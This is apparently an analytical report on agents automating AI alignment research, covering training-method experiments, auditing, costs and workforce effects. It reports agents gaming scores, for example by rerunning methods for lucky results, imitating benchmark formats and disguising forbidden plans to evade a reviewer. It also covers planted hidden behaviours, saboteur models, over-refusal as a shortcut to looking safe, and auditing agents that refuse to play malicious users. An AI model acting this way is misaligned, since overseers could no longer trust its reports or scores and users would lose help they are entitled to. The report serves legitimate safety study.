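This comparison doesn't test whether the agents had better ideas. The researchers submitted a plan and never saw a result. If a learning rate was too high or one benchmark didn't change, the idea scored zero and its author couldn't fix it. The agents saw a score after every attempt. Their figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, which would exceed the typical score even if all the methods were equally good. If scoring noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring of 150 identical methods would score about 8 points above its true value.

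In the deception results, the size of the agents' advantage depends on the comparison. According to Anthropic, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap over several runs, while the ideas of six researchers closed an average of 20 percent. But the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human idea. The two methods were also similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure, using its own honest answers as the target. The agents' version added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything.

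Chen and colleagues accept most of these objections. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They also say their 28 participants may not represent the strongest researchers, since people at the leading companies may have better incentives and more time.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid the researchers. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, while one human idea could cost up to $1,200. The $4 leaves out the graphics processors, which the $22 in the April study included. A low hourly rate also doesn't guarantee a cheap project. The April agents cost close to the $16,800 that two people would cost for a combined 112 hours at $150 an hour.

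### Starting from a human idea

The experiment most relevant to who is needed tested whether an experienced researcher could give the agents a better start. Chen and colleagues launched 30 new runs, each starting from one of the human ideas. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully and then try to improve it, but after a fair trial they could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

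Giving a team several human ideas did not help either. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues compared teams of five agents that started with no human idea, one shared idea, or a different idea for each agent, and ran each setup seven times. The different ideas made the early search more varied, but this advantage disappeared after about 20 methods, and the teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead.

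This seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting directions helped a great deal. The later result is based on more runs, since Wen and colleagues compared just one team of nine agents with another in the April study. The August agents were also newer, and they began with a survey of the literature, which may have given them the variety that people supplied in April. Because every agent had read methods that human researchers had invented, the August test shows only that one more human idea added little to the hundreds already in print.

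Even with this limit, the finding matters for the workforce. Coming up with a plausible training method looked like an expert task in Autor and Thompson's terms, and these researchers had spent years learning to do it. Where good benchmarks exist, agents now do it well enough that a day of thought from an experienced researcher makes no measurable difference.

The agents mostly improved the method that dominated the literature for each failure, so their work was not especially original. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers over the other. On two failures, however, the agents switched to a different training method midway because it scored better.

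A narrow search didn't seem to lower the scores, though it may have missed better methods. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues let agents train only methods that a judge model rated as surprising. The judges rated the winning methods as more novel than the human ideas, and these methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks as those from the ordinary runs. In the Petri audits, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse.

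### How often the agents cheated

After what happened in April, Chen and colleagues built more safeguards into the August study. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they could no longer extract labels one by one, and the operating system blocked access to the hidden test data. Afterwards, a monitor read the full record of every attempt, including the agents' written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever the monitor flagged.

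Cheating was confirmed in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one cheating entry, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

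The 2.4 percent includes only the attempts that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not. Reviewers may also miss errors that no agent intended, which is a separate and harder problem.

### From small models to Claude

Aligning a product takes more than fixing one fault in a small model, since a fix for deception might make sycophancy worse. So Chen and colleagues also had agents work on all ten dimensions of an audit at once, in open models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each run used twelve agents for seven days, with eight graphics processors per agent. That is about 16,000 processor-hours, compared with half an hour on one chip for the small model.

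All ten dimensions improved in both models, and fixing one rarely damaged another by much. The main difficulty was that refusing more requests is the easiest way to look safe. On the smaller of the two models, the best method that passed every check had a combined score of about 22 out of 100. Another reached 48 but failed the check for needless refusals, as did nearly all the rejected methods. The researchers had foreseen this problem and added the check in advance. Without it, the result counted as the agents' best would have been a less helpful model.

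A later experiment was closer to the long-term plan, in which a weaker AI system helps align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's production alignment training. Sonnet could write training data but not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

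Anthropic's description of this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure overstates what Sonnet achieved. Sonnet was aiming at a Petri audit of ten failures, and the 65 percent is its score on that same audit. Production training also has to deal with everything the audit leaves out. Chen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment, and they did not test whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks. Still, Sonnet was slightly weaker than the model it was improving by one general index of capability, so the agent doing this work doesn't have to be the more capable of the two.

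Others have built similar loops. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced A3, an agent that fixes safety failures with minimal human help. *ReSI* (2026) describes a loop that looks for a model's particular weaknesses and repeatedly updates it, subject to a fixed check on trade-offs.

People outside the large companies can do this too, at least on a small scale. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol a server with one graphics processor and a version of Google's Gemma model that someone had altered to stop it refusing harmful requests. After 12 hours, harmful answers on a held-out set of questions had fallen from 470 of 663 judgements to one, and the combined score had risen from 45.5 to 93.3, compared with 79.5 for the official release of Gemma. But the retrained model also refused harmless requests in 25 of 348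 judgements, up from none, which exceeded a limit Skye and Eam had set beforehand. The model had met that limit on the questions used during development, so, as in the single-benchmark runs, the problem appeared only when people tested the agent's work on new questions.

### Auditing other models

Agents can also look for failures that nobody has yet described. An alignment audit is a search for deception, hidden goals and similar problems in a model, usually before release. People used to do this by talking with the model for days. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), which reviews this work, Anthropic used auditing agents when it tested Claude Opus 4 before release. The company announced its auditing agents in July 2025, then released Petri in October and Bloom in December. Bloom generates a set of tests for any behaviour a researcher specifies.

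*AuditBench* (2026) tests how well investigator agents can identify hidden behaviours that researchers planted in 56 language models, often with extra training to stop the models from confessing. The agents' success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations.

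Some tools that performed well on their own did not help the auditing agent when it had to decide how to use them. Tools for reading a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that need only the model's outputs. So a better interpretability method doesn't necessarily make an agent a better auditor.

A person and an agent together have done well on an easier version of the task. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit process on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. The human auditor, using an auditing agent, identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. The sample was small, and the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did. Because a person took part throughout, the result also can't show what the agent would have caught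 alone.

*ANCHOR* reports that auditing agents often refuse to play a malicious user, or play one too weakly to get harmful results, which makes the model under test look safer than it is. Safety training can therefore make an agent a worse auditor.

### Building the tests

Every success so far has relied on a good test. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work towards without exploiting. In the August study, the researchers did this largely by hand, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark to check that the labels were right and that the test provoked the intended behaviour.

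If agents could build the tests as well, people would have much less left to do. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had agents at Meta, running on the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model, build benchmarks of research skill with ten tasks each and revise them over ten rounds. After each round, other models attempted the tasks, and a judge model checked for faults such as unfair grading or impossible questions.

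The agents managed every step, but the benchmark they built without human direction was far too easy, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 98 out of 100. Li and colleagues then gave the agents different amounts of direction for two benchmarks. One required judging whether researchers had answered a reviewer's criticism of their scientific paper, and the other tested whether an AI system could avoid proposing ideas that earlier studies had shown to fail.

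| Human direction | Opus 5 score, answering reviewers | Opus 5 score, avoiding failed ideas |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence on what to measure | 83.1 | 90.7 |
| Detailed specification and chosen sources | 65.9 | 84.4 |

Lower scores are better here because researchers can't learn what to improve from a test that every model passes. A sentence of direction helped a little, and a detailed specification helped much more, especially on the first benchmark. In a further experiment, on finding silent bugs in training code, expert advice halfway through made the tasks harder again.

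This is the reverse of the August result, where a detailed human idea made no difference. The most likely explanation is that the August agents had a reliable score and could find a good method on their own, whereas an agent that builds a test has to decide what is worth scoring. The evidence is thin, though, because the result without human direction comes from a single run, in which the agent also chose its own subject, and because difficulty is only part of what makes a benchmark good. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve. These tests also measured research ability rather than alignment, so they are stronger evidence about how well agents design evaluations than about any particular safety measure.

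### The same model without a score

Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the August agents, has also attempted research questions that came with no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each agent the central question of one of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra computing power for experiments, and full web access. The original researchers then reviewed each agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

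Both agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those of the original researchers. But they tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and left more than half of the money unspent.

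AI reviewers pointed out many of these problems during the work, but the agents added caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are limited evidence, and neither was chosen to represent alignment research. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. More capable models have also come out since. Still, the results contrast sharply with the August study, where agents running on the same model used negative feedback well, discarding methods that scored badly and trying again up to 200 times. The agents that wrote the papers received written criticism instead, with no score to show whether a change had improved the paper.

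It is unclear how much alignment research can be scored numerically. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists several tasks that can be, including finding planted faults in models, making models resistant to jailbreaks, and retraining small models. Whether a safety technique will keep working on more capable models is much harder to score. A few parts of safety research, such as auditing, have benchmarks, but there is no large, general one. Researchers who want to know whether they can safely delegate a task therefore mostly have to try it and check the result themselves.

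## Which parts of the work still depend on people?

Researchers spent much of 2026 learning from experience which tasks they can hand to agents. The evidence comes from surveys, company records and forecasts, and nearly all of it covers AI research in general, of which safety research is a small part.

AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The August experiment made that distinction less clear, because agents with a good metric to optimize came up with better methods than experienced researchers did. If people are still needed, it is probably to choose questions and decide what would count as an answer.

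### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked how much faster AI made their work and, separately, how much more valuable AI made it. In one version of the second question, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, an employer would need to replace them.

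The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR had expected a gap because people use AI for tasks that now take little time but don't matter much. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly benefit. In an earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic found that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise.

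Value is the better guide to how many researchers a funder will want. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and costs don't change, a field of 600 people shrinks to about 346 when each person becomes 3 times as productive, but to about 507 when each becomes 1.4 times as productive.

The survey can't establish which figure is right. METR found its respondents through GitHub, academic directories, X and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two questions. METR was able to look at the public work of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated.

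METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may do different work, but they also know about METR's experiment from early 2025, in which AI made experienced programmers 19 percent slower and the programmers overestimated its effect on their working time by 40 percentage points. METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. Programmers who had taken part before were 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits were 4 percent faster, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considers the new data unreliable because 30 to 50 percent of the programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed.

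People inside the AI companies report larger gains. In a March 2026 poll in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Its engineers were also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, this increase in code implies that coding agents alone had at least doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

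### Who leads the research

Researchers can use AI to double their output and still make every important decision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) attempts to estimate how often they no longer make all of those decisions. It estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

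The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It covers all of the company's AI research, so the share in safety research could be higher or lower. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

The rise is steep enough that people have started extrapolating it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The February and August figures alone don't support dates this precise. A straight line through them reaches 50 percent in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve, which the spread of new technologies often follows, would have reached it in October 2026.

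OpenAI announced in September that it had built its automated research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next target, for March 2028, is a system that could set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026). eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that OpenAI's agents do 3.1 days of work for every human workday. eWeek notes that this figure measures how much work people hand over and is weak evidence of how many researchers the agents could replace.

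If research still depended heavily on scarce human judgement, automating everything else should soon stop speeding it up. This doesn't seem to have happened yet. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks and that AI assistance accounts for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. The team saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year.

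This is weaker evidence about alignment research than it looks. The acceleration could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning about bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The two bottlenecks Anthropic reports are that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it and that staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

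### Choosing the next step

In ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people still make most of the planning decisions, and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Anthropic found this in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could do more of the planning. It reviewed real sessions in which its researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, and found 129 moments where the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

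Anthropic's best model in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time.

Anthropic chose moments when people had made a mistake, so the figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. In a footnote, the company reports the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong. There, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. Suppose these two sets cover every kind of moment, and a share $q$ of moments are ones where the researcher is about to go wrong. Claude would then have the better idea in a share

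$$0.64\,q + 0.20\,(1-q)$$

of all moments, which exceeds one half only if $q$ is above about 68 percent. Few researchers go wrong that often.

The 20 percent figure is also unfair to Claude, because it is hard to improve on a move already known to be good. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is probably the most useful result, because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. Researchers could already benefit from asking Claude for suggestions if they can tell which ones to follow.

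The test only covers small decisions, though. A researcher can tell within hours whether a debugging step was a good idea, but may need years to tell whether a research agenda was. Evidence that AI can choose good agendas will therefore arrive much later than evidence that it can choose good next steps, even if AI doesn't take much longer to develop that ability.

### From vague concerns to precise questions

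*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, March 2026) distinguishes between these kinds of judgement and is the most detailed forecast so far of which alignment tasks AI will take over. It lists five properties that make a task quick to automate: people can easily verify the output, the task is well specified, feedback arrives fast, plenty of training data exists, and the task doesn't draw on many different fields. These properties tend to occur together, so the paper sorts the work into four categories.

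| Category | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Run a standard set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated in 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Design a new test for sycophancy | Agents can do much of the empirical work by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle |
| Making concerns precise | Define deception well enough to be sure that a test measures it | Perhaps a twofold gain from AI, with no big change within 18 months |
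| Strategic judgement | Decide whether a research direction is worth pursuing | Last to go, and not within 18 months |

Africa thinks the third category is what holds most alignment research back. Researchers on three of the five agendas that Africa's team follows reported that they hadn't found the right precise questions. Someone who studies a model's "persona", for example, has to decide what a persona is in technical terms. It might be a cluster in the model's internal activity, or a state that the model returns to after a disturbance. The two definitions lead to different experiments, and no score shows which one captures what people were worried about. AI can propose definitions, but Africa expects people to keep choosing between them.

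Africa therefore recommends that funders stop paying for the capacity to implement experiments and instead support researchers with good taste and the tools they need to direct agents. Grants should go to the second and third categories, while Africa's own team should concentrate on the third and fourth. Africa has low confidence in the idea of hiring many people with good taste. That also seems the hardest part of the advice to follow, since the 2024 interviews behind MATS's three types of researcher revealed no reliable way to spot such people early.

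Africa's evidence is weakest for the work that people are supposed to keep doing. Africa knew of no good benchmark for making concerns precise, and the evidence on strategic judgement was mostly that nobody had claimed to automate it. The lack of a benchmark is a reason to expect slow progress, because agents have no score to improve. However, AI could also become good at this work without anyone measuring it.

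### How the forecasts have fared

Almost nine months later, the execution of specified tasks has gone roughly as Africa predicted. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make a small training program run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold one. But the prediction wasn't especially bold, since Leike had written two months before it that Claude wrote nearly all of his team's research code.

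Africa also forecast the length of task that AI could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Starting from 14.5 hours in March, and assuming that the length doubles every 129 days, the length after $t$ days is

$$14.5 \times 2^{t/129} \text{ hours}$$

By the end of October, this comes to about 50 hours, more than a normal working week. It would be 31 hours with a doubling time of 210 days, or 86 hours with one of 90 days. These forecasts are hard to check because the test became too easy. METR found that Mythos Preview could manage at least 16 hours, already near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

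The results for open-ended technical work are mixed. In August, agents designed and improved training methods for ten failures, and Africa hadn't expected them to get that far by then. But when Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions without a score, reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Africa's second category probably combines two kinds of work that AI is learning at very different speeds.

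The forecasts for the last two categories run until September 2027. In mid-2026, Anthropic reported large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals, which is consistent with those forecasts so far. One reason to doubt them is that experienced forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while METR estimated about 2. But that error mostly concerned well-defined tasks, and AI could easily keep beating expectations on those without getting much better at the rest.

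### What human direction adds

The October 2026 study by Li and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of the third category. To build a benchmark, an agent has to turn a vague aim, such as testing whether an AI system can recognise a dead-end idea, into tasks whose answers a program can grade. Li and colleagues concluded that people are still pivotal, especially in forming the idea, and that nobody yet knows how to delegate the decision about which problems are worth making difficult.

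Li and colleagues' agents built harder benchmarks from a detailed human specification, but people also chose the source material, such as public exchanges between reviewers and researchers. Someone who knew where to find good data might have produced much of the gain without having unusual taste. The team also had a view to defend, since Jason Weston, one of the study's senior researchers, had argued in 2025 that people and agents working together would get the best results.

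The most informative experiment may be the one on hidden bugs in training code. The agent's benchmark had stopped getting harder after five rounds, so Li and colleagues split the run in two. In one branch, the agent continued alone. In the other, a person gave three instructions:

1. Make the model under test work on a job that lasts several hours.
2. Build the task from complete files instead of excerpts.
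3. Grade the repair by checking how the repaired code behaves, instead of using a fixed checker.

Muse Spark, the model that ran the agents, scored 88.1 on the first branch's benchmark and 64.2 on the second's. The three instructions were the kind of practical advice a good experimenter gives a junior colleague, which belongs in Africa's second category. None of them concerned what to measure. People therefore contributed more than the choice of question, and an organisation that kept only its agenda-setters might lose that advice.

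The August agents gained nothing from a detailed human idea, probably because they had a trusted score to work towards. They could also draw on hundreds of published methods, while Li and colleagues' agents had much less to copy because good benchmarks of research skill are still scarce. Human direction seems to matter most where there is neither a trusted score nor a large literature. New areas of alignment research usually lack both, so people may be needed there for longer than in established areas.

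### One task in two jobs

Whether automation makes safety research easier to enter depends on the job. Writing code is an expert task for a research engineer because it is among the hardest parts of their work. For an agenda-setter, who decides what a team should study, it is an inexpert task that takes time away from harder ones.

Suppose a research engineer writes code, which requires 0.7 on Autor and Thompson's scale of expertise, runs experiments (0.6), and picks out odd results for a second look (0.5). An agenda-setter chooses questions (0.9), judges whether the results answer them (0.8), and also writes code (0.7). Agents then take over the coding and the experiments. Among 1,000 people with evenly spread expertise, the number who could work as a research engineer rises from 300 to 500. The number who could be an agenda-setter stays at 100, because choosing questions still requires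 0.9.

The agenda-setter's job does get more demanding in another sense. If AI makes a share $p$ of someone's work $s$ times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, their output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, applies here. An agenda-setter who spent 60 percent of the week on code and experiments, and now finishes them eight times as fast, can produce about 2.1 times as much. Even if that work took no time at all, the limit would be 2.5 times. At that point the whole week would go to choosing and judging, and each bad choice would waste more work than before. The entry threshold rises only if the job gains a task with a difficulty above 0.9, such as judging the output of many agents in areas the agenda-setter doesn't know well.

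People with excellent judgement who never learned to program, such as some philosophers, could also become agenda-setters once agents write the code.

The example's result for engineers assumes that organisations keep the two jobs separate. If picking out odd results is all that remains of the engineer's job, an employer may not want to hire anyone just for that, especially since Claude already reads most transcripts at Anthropic. The employer could merge the two jobs into a coordinator role that involves setting goals for agents and judging their output. Everyone in that role would have to choose questions, so only 100 of the 1,000 people would qualify. Of the 300 who could once have entered as engineers, 200 would have no way in. Automating coding can therefore let more people into the field or fewer, depending on how employers combine the remaining tasks.

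### The tasks of alignment research

To track automation, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. The table below applies a rougher version of this approach to alignment research. The placements are judgements based on the experiments and company reports so far, and another laboratory might place some tasks differently.

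| Task | Who does it now | For a research engineer | For an agenda-setter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the literature | Mostly agents | Inexpert | Inexpert |
| Reading transcripts | Mostly agents | Inexpert | Inexpert |
| Writing research code | Almost entirely agents | Expert | Inexpert |
| Running and debugging experiments | Mostly agents | Expert | Inexpert |
| Finding a method that raises a trusted score | Agents, where such a score exists | Expert | Inexpert |
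| Choosing the next experiment without a score | Mostly people, with suggestions from agents | Expert | Inexpert |
| Building a test | People and agents together | Expert | Expert |
| Judging whether a result answers the question | Mostly people, with AI reviewers | Expert | Expert |
| Making a vague concern precise | People, with AI as a brainstorming partner | Rarely part of the job | Expert |
| Choosing a research agenda | People | Not part of the job | Expert |

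Agents have taken over three of the research engineer's expert tasks, at least where a trusted score exists, and none of the agenda-setter's. But three expert tasks in the engineer's column still involve people. An engineer who can build a good test or notice that a result doesn't answer the question still has a demanding job. If building a test requires expertise of 0.75, automating the coding task, which requires 0.7, doesn't qualify anyone new for the job. The figure of 500 qualified people in the example above applies only to engineers who never had to do such tasks, which is probably truer of junior staff at large laboratories than of anyone at a small organisation.

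### If AI develops research taste

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, like explaining why a joke is funny. In the model, acquiring it would finally remove the agenda-setter's hardest task. The next hardest, judging whether results answer the question, requires 0.8 in the example, so 200 people would qualify instead of 100.

That gain depends on choosing questions and judging answers being separate skills, but they probably draw on much of the same knowledge. An AI system that could choose promising questions might soon be able to judge answers too. The threshold for entering the field would then fall a long way, though there might be little work left for new entrants.

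AI could also make taste less valuable without acquiring it. Suppose one of twenty possible approaches works, and an experienced researcher can rule out fifteen in advance. If each test costs $1,000, the researcher's taste saves $15,000. If the cost falls to $100 per test, it saves only $1,500. Africa raises a similar possibility, that taste may just be a way to shorten a search that machines can do in full.

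This conflicts with Africa's main argument, that good direction becomes more valuable as execution gets easier. Which effect is larger depends on whether people can recognise success. If they have a score they trust, they can run every experiment and keep the one that scores best, so taste matters less. Otherwise someone has to interpret each result, and taste becomes more valuable because there is more to judge. Alignment research has many problems of both kinds, so researchers with good taste could lose much of their advantage in one area and gain in another.

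A widely available model with good research taste would help newcomers most. A graduate student could ask it which of five projects an experienced researcher would choose, and why. But if most of the field asked the same model, many organisations might work on the same questions, much as Anthropic's April agents settled on similar ideas. The field could then have fewer independent views about what to study than it does today, even if it had more people and organisations.

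Laboratories would also have a reason to keep people choosing the research questions even after AI gets better at it. Some alignment researchers study whether current models are deceiving their developers. A model that was doing so could steer them towards other questions, and each of its suggestions might look sensible on its own. To guard against this, a laboratory would need at least a few people who can develop their own research agenda and notice what the model's agenda leaves out. That takes about as much expertise as setting an agenda does now, so the entry threshold for those jobs would hardly fall.

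## Does AI let more people and smaller organisations do safety research?

A philosopher or a statistician who can't program can now have an agent write and run the code for an alignment experiment. They still have to know enough about the subject to direct the agent, and somebody has to pay for it. They also need a model to experiment on, and AI companies keep their most capable models to themselves.

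### Coding skill and subject knowledge

The best evidence on how much skill it takes to direct a coding agent comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20 percent of other decisions.

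Claude also rated how expert each user seemed, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely users gave instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating reflects expertise in the task, not the person's career. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a script must enforce and spot the case the script gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

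A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user got what they wanted and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. Even experts met this strict standard in only about a third of sessions.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
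| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Giving up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Occupation mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other jobs. Each of the ten largest occupational groups had a success rate within seven percentage points of that of software workers. Managers did slightly better than software workers, perhaps because directing an agent is a bit like managing people. They may also be more likely to confirm in writing that they got what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

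Being a programmer therefore makes little difference. Understanding the problem helps a lot up to the intermediate level, but only slightly beyond it. The two-scale model of knowledge predicts roughly this pattern when AI supplies the programming. If safety research works the same way, someone with a decent grasp of the subject could get most of the benefit of using an agent without years of specialisation. But a brilliant economist who has never read about reward hacking would start as a novice.

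These figures have a few limitations. Claude rated expertise from the same transcripts it used to judge success, and a user whose session is going badly gives Claude more to correct, so some people may look like novices because they failed. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, value, month, subject and broad type of occupation, but that doesn't solve this problem. Non-programmers who choose to use a coding agent are also probably not typical of non-programmers. Finally, the study leaves out sessions with no person in the conversation, which is how the agents in the April and August experiments worked.

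The larger problem is that success here means the user got working code or whatever else they asked for. A weak-to-strong experiment can pass every test and still make an uninformative comparison. A novice might not notice, and would confirm that the session went well. Subject knowledge could easily be worth more in research than these numbers suggest.

### Who gained most in earlier trials

The first trials of generative AI raised hopes that it would narrow skill gaps. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,000 customer support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. With it, workers resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled workers gained most, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and gave slightly worse answers. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave about 450 professionals short writing tasks and let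 half of them use ChatGPT. The weaker writers again gained most.

Customer support has many routine cases, and an AI assistant can pass on what the best workers already do. This is less true of running a business. When Otis and colleagues gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, the owners who were already doing well improved and those who were struggling did worse, possibly because the struggling owners asked about harder problems.

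Alignment research seems closer to the Kenyan case, since much of the difficulty is knowing which advice to ignore. But no randomised trial seems to have tested how AI changes the gap between strong and weak alignment researchers. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper on a materials laboratory, should not count as evidence either way, because MIT announced in 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data. The paper had reported that AI nearly doubled the output of the best scientists and did little for the weakest third.

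These trials also tested assistants that made suggestions to people already doing the job. A newcomer directing an agent may depend on it for steps they could not do or check themselves.

### What a $50,000 grant buys

Suppose a small group has a $50,000 grant. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers, the grant would pay one person for about eight weeks. If the group already has someone to run the project, it can spend the money on agents and computing power instead.

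The table shows estimated costs for two sizes of project from the August study: five agents working for 48 hours on a small model, each with one graphics processor, and twelve agents working for seven days on a larger model, each with eight. Both estimates use $4 an hour per agent, which was the cost in the small runs, and an assumed $3 an hour to rent each processor.

| | Small-model run | Large-model run |
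|---|---|---|
| Agents' model use | $960 | $8,064 |
| Graphics processors | $720 | $48,384 |
| Total | $1,680 | $56,448 |
| Total if model use becomes 13 times cheaper | $794 | $49,004 |

The grant would pay for 29 small runs but fall just short of paying for one large run. Real projects would cost more, because these figures exclude failed starts and the models that monitor and score the agents' work. Still, a group of two or three people could repeat the small experiments several times, which would have been infeasible if each idea had needed weeks of an engineer's time.

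The last row of the table is based on *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did it for 0.04 cents a question.

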